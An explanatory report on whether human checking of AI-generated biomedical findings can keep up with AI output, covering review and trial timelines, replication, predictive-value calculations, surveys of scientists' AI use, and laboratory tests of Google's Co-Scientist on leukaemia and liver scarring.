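# Can humans verify AI-generated biomedical findings as fast as AI produces them?

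## How a biomedical finding is checked and how long each check takes

A biomedical finding is a claim about biology or medicine that researchers offer as supported by evidence. A claim that nobody has tested yet is a hypothesis. Verification is any check on whether a finding is true, from rereading a citation to running a clinical trial with thousands of patients. AI systems now propose hypotheses, analyse datasets and design candidate drugs in hours or days. Many of these systems are AI agents, which are language models that are given a goal and tools, then plan and carry out many steps by themselves. Most checks still take as long as laboratories, journals, hospitals and regulators need to complete them. If checking falls behind, scientists and doctors must either rely on untested claims or leave possibly useful ones unused.

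*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a protein-design campaign that illustrates the difference in speed between AI design and laboratory testing. Anthropic asked its AI model, Claude, to design minibinders, small proteins meant to bind tightly to a target protein, in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins, a step that takes weeks. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their target. The tests showed only whether the proteins bind, and Anthropic notes that a tight binder is only the first step towards a drug. Tests on one further target gave no usable result because the target protein clumped together.

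### The checks, from a reference to a drug approval

A finding can go through seven kinds of check. Few findings go through all of them, and the order varies. For example, a company can test a molecule in mice and then in patients before any journal has reviewed the work.

| Check | Typical time | What a pass can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up citations, reading code | Minutes to hours | The sources exist and support the text; the code matches the described method |
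| Peer review | Three to four months from submission to acceptance | Specialists found the methods and reasoning acceptable |
| Reproduction | Hours to days, if data and code are available | The same analysis of the same data returns the same result |
| Replication | Up to about four years | The result holds in new data |
| Cell and animal experiments | Weeks for a simple test, many months for mice | The effect occurs in that cell type or animal |
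| Phase I, II and III trials | About 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years | Mainly safety, then early evidence of benefit, then benefit in a large group of patients |
| Regulatory review | About 1.3 years | The evidence is good enough to allow sale for a stated use |

The first check requires only careful reading. A reader can look up a reference to see whether the cited paper exists and supports the sentence, though the cited paper may itself be wrong. Reading the code may reveal that the analysis counts some patients twice, but it will not reveal a faulty measurement already in the dataset.

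It can be hard to tell from documents who made a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had discovered a new enzyme system. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that around 950 agents had searched a large DNA database for it, and that nobody yet knows what the system does. In *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (Irish Times, 2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen objected that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. A search of published papers is unlikely to resolve that dispute.

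Peer review takes months, though less time than many scientists' complaints suggest. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres, 2026) measured the time from submission to acceptance for 7.76 million articles in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. The medians were 90 to 118 days, depending on the authors' gender, and changed little between 2003 and 2024. These figures exclude time spent at journals that had earlier rejected the paper. Other estimates are longer. *Review and Publication Times and Reporting Across Journals on Health Policy*, which covers 57 journals, reports a median of 198 days to a final decision after review. *Our AI-Powered Discoveries Are Trapped in a Predigital System* (Chew, 2026) gives 12 to 18 months from preprint (a manuscript posted online before review) to journal publication,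 though the reference for that figure dates from 2013.

Journals can shorten peer review. According to *Biology Open 2025*, the journal cut its median time to a first reviewed decision to 8 days, and to a final decision to 36 days, in a year when it sent 189 manuscripts to reviewers. But even on a faster schedule, reviewers usually judge a written account without repeating the experiments, so they can miss data that are plausible but wrong.

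Reproduction, which means running the same analysis again on the same data, is a more thorough check, and AI can speed it up. Anthropic gave Claude the raw instrument files that a contract laboratory had recorded to confirm a compound's identity and purity. Claude returned its two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after its first measurement. Agreement like this rules out a calculation error but not a contaminated sample or a badly designed experiment, because both analyses use the same data.

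The main obstacle to checking published biomedical work is access to the data. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, looked for the data behind 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. They found at least some public data for four of the experiments. After writing to the original authors, they still had no data for 68% of them.

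A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the result holds. In a project by Errington and colleagues, each replication took 197 weeks on average, close to four years. Choosing the experiments and writing a detailed plan took 30 weeks, peer review of the plan 19, preparation 12, laboratory work 90, analysis and writing 24, and peer review of the report 22. Without the two rounds of review, it would still have taken three years. The team set out to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. None of the 193 was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original authors. In one case, the team waited more than a year for a legal agreement to transfer a single piece of DNA, then gave up and rebuilt it.

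An unfinished replication is weaker evidence against the original finding than it may seem. The plan for replicating one brain-tumour study required at least 80% of the cells to carry a particular gene before the animal experiment could start. The team never reached that level, even with new cells and the original authors' advice, so the original claim remained untested. Errington and colleagues explain that such a failure may reflect a flaw in the first study or a step that somebody forgot to write down.

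The first physical test of a new hypothesis is usually an experiment on cells or tissue outside a living body, called an in vitro experiment. Animal experiments take longer because the animals have to grow. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that some disease models give no meaningful result until the animals have aged. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare all this laboratory work to a "diagnostic machine" that separates the hypotheses worth testing in patients from the rest. They interpret the cancer replications as evidence that this process currently lets through many findings that do not replicate.

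Human trials take up most of the remaining time. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives about 10.5 years from the start of Phase I to approval for drugs in the decade to 2020. The table's figures for the three phases and the regulator's review come from the same data, and all of these figures describe only successful drugs. The time has not fallen steadily since then. In a series from IQVIA, a company that collects data on drug development, the median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), then 10 in 2025 (IQVIA, 2026). Finding patients accounts for a large part of this time, with a median of more than 16 months for enrolment alone, according to a separate IQVIA article (2026).

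Some drugs take less time. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that 72 new drugs for rare diseases took a median of 7.2 years from the first trial to the application for approval, which excludes the regulator's review. Even an approved drug may have side effects too rare to show up in a trial of a few thousand people.

### Why mathematics is easier to check

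In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can do the decisive check. It goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. The check takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it. A proof that passes is correct, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

An AI system can produce thousands of wrong candidates with little harm if a program can reject them the same day. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes that where checking takes almost no effort, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Anthropic likewise says that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields with fast verification, and that several long-standing problems posed by the mathematician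 Paul Erdős are now solved each month.

Testing a wrong hypothesis in biology uses up cells, animals and staff time, and the result is seldom final. A compound that shrinks tumours in mice may do nothing for patients, and one that fails in a cell line may have failed because of the dose. Zitnik describes the feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy, which makes it hard for AI systems to learn from their mistakes and for people to catch them. Standards of proof also vary between fields. In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright contrasts the mathematical consistency that physicists can rely on with the laboratory tests and clinical trials of biology and medicine, and doubts that any single framework could verify every scientific claim.

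### Three calculations

If an AI system produces 100 ideas a month and a laboratory can test 10, the backlog of untested ideas grows by 90 a month and reaches 1,080 after a year. If the system then stopped, the laboratory would need nine more years to test them all. Even if a better system produced 1,000 ideas a month, the laboratory could still test only 10. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half the researchers in a survey by Google and MIT said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing.

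The group can test only a tenth of its ideas, so a great deal depends on how it ranks them. Suppose 10 of each month's 100 ideas are true. If the group picks at random, it will test one true idea in an average month; with a perfect ranking, it would test all ten. Testing only the top-ranked ideas shows whether they work, but not whether the ranking was better than chance. To measure that, a reader who commented on Blekhman's essay proposed also testing two or three low-ranked candidates in each of several screens and comparing their hit rate with that of the top ones.

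The backlog concerns the number of ideas in the queue. How long a single project takes is a separate matter, and for that Blekhman turns to Amdahl's law, a rule from engineering. If a task takes up a fraction p of a project's time and someone makes that task s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses make up 5% of a project. Doing both 100 times faster would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1 / (0.95 + 0.0005), or about 1.05, so a five-year project would end about 13 weeks early. An infinitely fast AI would save about one more day. The other 95% includes 12 to 18 months to win a grant, ethics approval, recruitment of participants, failed experiments and peer review.

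The conclusion depends heavily on the 5%, which is an assumption. If the accelerated task had taken up half the project, the same 100-fold speedup would have nearly halved the project's length. Protein design may be such a case, since Anthropic says that designing a binder from scratch used to take months per target, while the laboratory test takes weeks. Design is a much smaller share of developing a whole drug. The 10.5 years from Phase I to approval begin after the design work ends, so faster design alone does not shorten them.

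Blekhman's example of a real gain is Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory that can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman thinks these changes contributed more to the speed than the AI did.

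The last calculation is about trust in the results that do come back. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that it depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with, as well as on the quality of the test. In his formula,

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α),

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, 1 − β is the study's power (the chance that it detects a real effect), and α is the false-positive rate (the chance that it reports an effect when none exists).

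If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and 100 of the hypotheses are true, the tests will detect 80 of them. They will also give a positive result for 45 of the 900 false ones, so 80 of the 125 positives, or 64%, are true. If only 10 of the 1,000 are true, tests with the same power and false-positive rate will detect 8 and give about 50 false positives, so only 14% of the positives are true.

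| Hypotheses that are true | Positives that are true | The same, with 10% bias | After a second, independent positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 39% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 5% | 72% |

The column on bias uses an extension of the formula and assumes that selective reporting or flexible methods turn a tenth of the analyses that should have been negative into positives. Ioannidis gives a more extreme example from genetics, in which perhaps ten of 100,000 gene variants have a real link to schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just passes the usual 5% threshold has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being one of the ten. He concludes that findings are less reliable in fields that test more relationships and select them less carefully beforehand. That description fits an AI system that produces ideas in bulk without a good filter.

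The final column shows why replication is worth the effort. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, simplified the formula. A positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the power divided by the false-positive rate, here 80/5, or 16. A second positive multiplies them by 16 again, provided the two studies do not share a mistake. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made the general case for replication. They also cited a survey of links between genes and common diseases in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

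### What the calculations leave out

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply to Ioannidis's similarly titled paper, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they found his proof partly circular, because in his model even a strong study can provide little evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses another simplification in the model, which classifies every hypothesis as true or false even though many real effects vary in size. The percentages above are therefore best read as a comparison between well-chosen and badly chosen sets of hypotheses, not as an estimate of how much of the literature is wrong.

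The calculations also hold the share of true hypotheses fixed, and AI may raise it. In Anthropic's campaign, 22% to 35% of the designs bound to their targets, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. If the share of true hypotheses rose from 10% to 30%, the positive predictive value in the example would rise from 64% to 87%. However, most of Anthropic's targets were well-studied benchmarks, and binding is much easier to predict than benefit to a patient. Results further along in development may also be improving. IQVIA (2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase I over the latest three-year window, but Phase I mainly tests safety, so this is little evidence of whether the drugs work.

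Not every idea needs a laboratory test. Some repeat each other, some conflict with existing data, and some would change nothing if they were true. Cory-Wright recommends automated checks wherever possible, and these could eliminate many weak ideas before laboratory work begins. If the group in the first example could safely discard 900 of its 1,080 waiting ideas without testing them, its laboratory would need a year and a half to test the remaining 180.

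## What scientists report about untested ideas, checking time and trust

The laboratory that has 100 ideas a month and can test 10 was an invented example. In September 2026, a team from Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT research group FutureTech published evidence on how many real laboratories resemble it. Their paper, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), combines a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's AI model Gemini and an inventory of 2,690 specialised AI models.

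### The survey by Google and MIT

The Gemini data give an idea of what scientists ask a general-purpose AI to do. The team removed conversations unrelated to work, then kept those from occupations where research is common. About 360,000 conversations probably concerned real research tasks, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Quantitative analysis and modelling made up about 42% of them. Neither these conversations nor the inventory can show whether the AI's answers were right or whether anyone tested them. The study relies on the survey for the backlog and the time spent on checking.

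| Answer | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Uses some form of AI every day | 47% | All respondents |
| AI saves time | About 75% | All respondents |
| Main bottleneck has moved to a later stage in the past two years | 44% | All respondents |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% | All respondents |
| Physical experiments and data collection are the main constraint | 24% | All respondents |
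| More than a tenth of the saved time goes on checking AI output | 88% or 89% | Those who save time |
| More than a quarter of the saved time goes on checking AI output | 46% | Those who save time |

The best-known result, an average saving of nearly seven hours a week, covers only the scientists who reported a net saving (THE Journal, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). If the remaining quarter broke even, the average across all respondents would be about five hours. Scientists put most of the saved time back into research, with nearly 30% going into producing more output, about 20% into experiments and data collection, and another 20% into harder questions.

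Gamble rounds the 41% with a growing backlog up to "nearly half". Physical experiments and data collection were the most common main constraint, named by a quarter of respondents overall and by 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study, gave the 89% figure in an interview with Hall for *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Gamble, who also interviewed him, reports 88%. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a tenth of that is about 40 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. It is unclear whether respondents had already subtracted this time when they estimated their net saving.

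Health and life scientists reported spending the highest share of their saved time on checking, according to Gamble, who gives no number for them. She explains that checking in these fields means testing in a laboratory. But an hour or two a week is too little for most cell experiments, let alone animal ones, so the answers probably cover mainly desk checks, such as rereading a source or rerunning an analysis, while the laboratory work shows up in the backlog.

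### Doubts about the survey

All these figures are scientists' own estimates. Nobody counted the hypotheses in laboratory notebooks or timed the checks, and few people can accurately recall how long their list of ideas was three years ago. The team recruited respondents through online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent AI users, as Hall notes. With 637 respondents, chance alone could shift the 41% by about four percentage points either way, and a biased panel could shift it further.

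Google sells AI, which is a reason to be wary of the seven-hour figure. It is less of a reason to doubt the reported backlog or checking time, because both make AI look less useful. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the backlog to grow. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory has lost a technician or a grant, and asking scientists whether theirs has grown does not show which cause was responsible.

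Codreanu told Gamble that his team's survey also did not specifically assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects that most are plausible enough to be worth considering. If he is wrong, much of the backlog could be discarded without loss.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) comes closer to measuring quality. The study asked scientists who had recently posted a preprint in the life sciences, medicine, chemistry or the social sciences to judge ideas that AI had generated from their own work. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, and 6,749 scientists replied. They rated how new, feasible and likely to be true each idea was, and said whether they would take it up. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. None of the AI models proposed,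 unprompted, that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely. The ratings are expert opinions about untested ideas, so they cannot show how many of the ideas experiments would support.

AI may also be changing which ideas scientists choose to test. In the Google survey, more than 60% of scientists said that AI had broadened their research, but nearly half said it pushed them towards safer, more incremental projects. Fewer than 30% had become more willing to take on risky ones. Safer hypotheses are more likely to be true, so a positive result from testing them is more trustworthy. But scientists also learn less from it, because they already partly expected it.

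### How much faster biomedical research could become

The backlog will keep growing if AI speeds up thinking more than it speeds up experiments. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues tried to estimate both speed-ups in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025). They divided a biomedical project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication. Eight are cognitive tasks, which consist of handling information and making decisions. The other, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They then searched the literature for reported speed-ups and interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers.

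They concluded that the AI of the time could make research about twice as fast. Future systems might speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times. At both upper limits, a laboratory that can now test every idea it has could test only one in four.

The reported speed-ups behind these estimates vary enormously:

| Task | Without AI or automation | With it | Speed-up |
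|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing measurements of single cells | 10–20 minutes | 5 minutes | 2–4 times |
| Finding genes whose activity differs between samples | 10–12 hours | 5 minutes | 120–140 times |
| A whole computer-based research project | 7–14 weeks | 8 hours | 150–300 times |
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 times |
| Engineering a protein, including shipping delays | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2 times |
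| Running 688 chemistry experiments | Half a day each | 8 days in total | About 40 times |

The largest speed-up figures compare a program's running time with the time people need for similar work, and the two times often come from different sources. For the gene analysis, two bioinformatics facilities reported that such a job takes 10 to 12 hours, while the developers of an AI agent reported the five minutes. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to check the agent's analysis. If a scientist spent one hour checking it, the speed-up would fall from more than 120 times to about 10. That is still a large gain, but checking would take up most of the total time, so a faster agent would barely help.

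The protein project is a better guide to laboratory work because its developers reported what happened in practice. The project took six months, including shipping delays. They thought better planning could cut this to two months, and running continuously could cut it to one or two weeks. So the same equipment could give a speed-up of one to about 50 times, depending on deliveries and scheduling. Hebenstreit and colleagues name other limits that better AI would not remove, including the pace of biological processes, access to data and the need for human oversight.

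The eight researchers doubted that AI would make designing or running experiments much faster. They thought large gains were more plausible in writing, reviewing and publishing papers. If they are right, journals could receive many more papers without a matching increase in experimental evidence.

All eight also worried about how quickly the scientific community could take up new tools. Uptake has since been very uneven, judging by two figures in *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, a Japanese article series on how AI will change biologists' lives. In a preprint from August 2026, a research group estimated that 89% of biomedical papers published in December 2025 contained signs of AI-assisted wording, which does not mean that AI wrote them. At a drug-industry conference in London in April 2026, with about 300 participants, only 1% of voters named the wet laboratory as an area where AI was creating value,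 though the vote measured only opinion. The wide gap between these figures still fits what the eight researchers expected.

### How scientists decide whether to trust an answer

Surveys of AI use give only indirect evidence of trust, because a scientist may use AI every day and still check every line. The Japanese series cites a 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers in 117 countries and regions. About 44% said they always or almost always used AI when gathering information, about 45% when polishing a paper, and 23.5% when doing peer review, where mistakes are harder to spot. In February 2025, an academic publisher released an earlier survey of about 5,000 researchers, which found that life scientists were more cautious than researchers in any other field. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result may be out of date.

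The series suggests that scientists use AI more for tasks where mistakes take less effort to notice. A scientist can judge corrected English by reading it, but has to run a search to catch an invented reference. Noticing a plausible error in an explanation takes knowledge of the field, and noticing a wrong prediction about a cell may take an experiment. This would explain why biologists rely on AI for text and much less for work at the bench, though not entirely, since robots and laboratory space also cost money.

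*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) takes the stricter view that researchers can tell a supported answer from a misread or invented one only by redoing the work. The Google survey suggests that they rarely do. Scientists who repeated everything AI did for them would save no time, yet about half of those who save time spend a quarter or less of the saved time on checking. Lighter checks are sometimes adequate. Looking up a reference takes far less time than finding it did, and a known test case can expose a bug in a program. In other cases, scientists must be accepting answers they have not fully checked.

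As a remedy, the paper proposes having an AI system list every assumption it has added to a problem. A person approves or rejects each one, and Lean, a proof-checking program, then verifies the reasoning that follows. The person no longer has to read the whole argument. For a claim about a disease, though, the doubtful part is usually an assumption, such as that a protein behaves in patients as it does in a dish, and someone still has to test it.

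Many checks are informal. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes scientists who run AI-written code and compare the result with what they expect from their knowledge of the data. It likens these scientists to "calibrated instruments". An experienced scientist can catch an absurd result this way in seconds. But a wrong result that matches expectations will pass, and a correct but surprising one may look like a bug, so the method works worst for the discoveries that would matter most. The study recommends that programming tools show what somebody has already checked, such as whether the code ran and whether its output matched known values. Scientists currently have to devise most of the checks themselves.

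OpenAI's usage data offer a rough measure of how often scientists question an answer. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for greater expertise. The measure is rough because a follow-up may only ask for a shorter paragraph, and a check against a textbook doesn't appear in the chat. In the accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All the scientists in the study had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so sceptics were probably underrepresented.

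### Did laboratories always have too many ideas?

The backlog of untested ideas may predate AI, since scientists may always have had more ideas than they could test. The Google survey cannot rule this out because it has no comparable figures from before AI, and scientists in 2015 might also have reported growing backlogs. A long list of ideas also does no harm by itself, because an untested hypothesis misleads people only when someone treats it as a finding.

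Choosing which ideas to test matters more when AI generates far more of them than a laboratory can test. DeepTech gives the example of a group that used to have ten good ideas a month and could test eight, so even a careless choice left out only two. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 and the laboratory can now test ten, it must leave out 90, and nearly everything depends on the choice. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues the same about science as a whole, saying that selection and physical evidence become the harder constraints once reasoning is abundant.

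A longer list can even leave a laboratory worse off. Suppose a group can test ten ideas a month and thinks of 20, four of which are true. If it picks ten at random, it will test two true ideas on average. If AI then adds 80 ideas, four of which are true, the combined list contains twice as many true ideas, but a random ten will include fewer than one on average. The group could avoid the loss by ignoring the AI's ideas, or gain from them if it could rank the list well. The laboratory head's answer therefore holds only for groups that can tell good ideas from bad ones before testing them.

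Experts could do the ranking, but reading 100 proposals a month takes time away from experiments. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh an easy, minor experiment against an expensive one that might matter much more. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also recommends that AI systems consider the cost of a test when they propose it. It predicts that without this and investment in laboratories, automated idea generation will only move the backlog to the laboratory bench.

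Automated ranking has been weak so far. In the study by Evans, AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A smaller model trained on those ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and was nearly as consistent as human peer reviewers. But the scientists favoured ideas similar to their own. A model that learns from their ratings will probably favour such ideas too, so a laboratory that uses it to shorten its list may discard the most original ideas first.

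## Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin: from ranked ideas to cell experiments

An AI system that ranked hypotheses well would greatly help a laboratory that can test only a few of them. Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, both rank the hypotheses they generate, and researchers have tested some of the top-ranked ones in human cells. *Nature* published papers on both systems on 19 May 2026. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that most of the hypotheses are simple claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Such claims are easier to test than a theory of how a disease arises.

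### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks ideas

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. A scientist types in a research goal, with any limits on acceptable answers. The agents then work in a loop:

1. A generation agent searches the web for papers and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
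2. A reflection agent reviews the drafts. It quickly discards the obviously flawed ones, searches the literature to judge whether the others are correct and new, and breaks hypotheses into assumptions that it examines one at a time.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and decides which is better. Top-ranked ideas get a simulated debate of several turns, and the others get a single comparison.
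4. An evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea.
5. A meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. Every new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. In the standard chess formula, a player with rating A has an expected score against a player with rating B of

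1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. After each match, the winner takes points from the loser and takes more if the result was unexpected.

In Co-Scientist, a language model decides each match between ideas by comparing two written proposals, without any new measurements of cells or patients. A high rating therefore means that the model usually chooses that idea over its competitors. If the model is biased toward drugs with many published papers, for example, more matches will measure that bias more precisely without correcting it.

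Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's best hypotheses received higher ratings the longer it worked. The system produces these ratings itself, so the rise is good evidence that it improves by its own standard. Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank its answers to 11 biomedical problems against those of three other AI models, without telling them which model wrote which answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but this was only slightly better than the average of about 2.5 that each system would have received if the experts had ranked them at random.

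The automated reviewer was also weak at recognising correct answers. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, it would have scored the correct one higher about 52% of the time, or 60% with feedback from the meta-review agent, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much better at recognising old ideas when it could search the web. It gave published hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.1 out of 10 without search and 2.4 with it. Newer models would probably do better on all these measures, since Gemini 2.0 was already well out of date when the paper appeared.

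### The leukaemia experiments

Approved drugs are attractive candidates for new uses because doctors already know a lot about their safety. Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for possible uses against 34 types of cancer, a total of 78,200 drug-cancer pairs. They focused the laboratory tests on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

| Stage | Number | Result |
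|---|---|---|
| Drugs and cancer types searched | 2,300 and 34 | A ranked list |
| Top candidates shown to oncologists | 30 | Oncologists chose 5 |
| Drugs tested in leukaemia cells | 5 | 3 active |
| Candidates proposed as new, then tested | 3 | 1 active |
| Drug combinations tested | 7 | Mostly synergistic in one cell line, mixed in another |

A clinician wrote the request in less than an hour, and reviewing the results took about three hours. The oncologists favoured drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse and treatment resistance, rather than simply taking the five highest-ranked. The result therefore reflects both Co-Scientist's ranking and the doctors' judgement.

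Binimetinib, a drug for advanced melanoma, gave the most striking result in this first group. In three of the four leukaemia cell lines, it produced half its maximum effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar, while a comparison line of non-leukaemic cells needed a much higher dose. But an earlier Phase II trial had already tested binimetinib alone in patients whose leukaemia carried RAS mutations and had returned or resisted treatment, and had found limited benefit.

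Co-Scientist suggested giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients instead, on the theory that it might make their cancer more sensitive to chemotherapy. The cell experiments tested the drug alone, so they provide little evidence about that theory. In a later analysis, the system recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, because it should interact less with common antifungal medicines. Gottweis and colleagues present this recommendation as a successful result, but nobody has tested it, and these patients resemble those in the disappointing trial.

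For the next experiment, the team asked for drugs that nobody had previously tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory, and gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback. Experts picked three of the proposals. Two, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect. The third, KIRA6, blocks a protein that helps cells cope with stress, and its effect varied widely between cell lines:

| Cell line | Leukaemia? | KIRA6 needed for half the maximum effect |
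|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Yes | 10 nanomolar |
| NOMO-1 | Yes | 144 nanomolar |
| TK6 | No | 180 nanomolar |
| HL-60 | Yes | 870 nanomolar |
| MOLM-13 | Yes | 1,750 nanomolar |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the non-leukaemic TK6 cells. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 were less sensitive than TK6, so a dose strong enough to work on them would probably harm TK6 cells too. The team suggests that KIRA6 may work best against leukaemias made up of primitive, stem-like cells. This is reasonable, but the idea came from these results, so it needs to be tested on other stem-like leukaemia cells.

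Laboratories cannot test every drug combination, because a list of 2,300 drugs contains about 2.6 million pairs and two billion sets of three. In MOLM-13 cells, most of Co-Scientist's seven combinations were synergistic, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a cells, some were antagonistic, meaning the drugs weakened each other. The team did not report a comparison with randomly chosen combinations, so it is unclear how much the AI's choices helped.

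These experiments show that certain drugs inhibit certain leukaemia cells in a dish, in three independent repeats. They give only a rough idea of how often Co-Scientist is right, because three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They also don't test how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, or how the surrounding bone marrow protects cancer cells. Gottweis and colleagues call the tests a "viability check" and describe their validation as preliminary. They write that large-scale experimental validation is "infeasible" because it takes too much time and too many resources.

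### A head-to-head test on liver scarring

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University compared drug targets chosen by Co-Scientist with those chosen by a scientist. They studied liver scarring, which can lead to cirrhosis. They asked Co-Scientist which of the proteins that control gene activity might be worth blocking, and it proposed three types of target. Gary Peltz, the geneticist who led the work, chose two others after reading the literature. The team tested drugs against all five in organoids (small clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells) exposed to a chemical signal that causes scarring.

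Drugs against two of the AI's three targets blocked the scarring without harming the cells. One was vorinostat, an approved cancer medicine. The drug against the third target did not work and was toxic. Neither of Peltz's choices reduced scarring.

The AI's two successes out of three, against the scientist's none out of two, come from only five targets. If two of the five were going to work no matter who chose them, both would fall among the AI's three picks 30% of the time by chance. The AI was also compared with only one scientist. Drugs against one of his targets had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models, so there was good reason to test it. Either the mice or the organoids may be misleading about that target, and this experiment cannot show which.

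Unlike a patient's liver, the organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. The team also added the drugs at the same time as the scarring signal, so the experiment tested whether a drug prevents new scarring, whereas many patients already have scars when they see a doctor.

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". Guan and colleagues had measured how the scarring signal changed the packaging of DNA around 636 genes. The 91% is the reduction in the number of affected genes with vorinostat, not in the amount of scar tissue. A drug against the AI's other successful target reduced these packaging changes by only 43% and still blocked scarring.

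### A question with an unpublished answer

Checking the AI's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance was almost immediate because the experiments were already finished. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes between bacteria. These pieces build their own virus-like shells and turn up in more species of bacteria than the researchers could explain. The team eventually found that the shells attach to tails from many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and that different tails let the shells enter different species.

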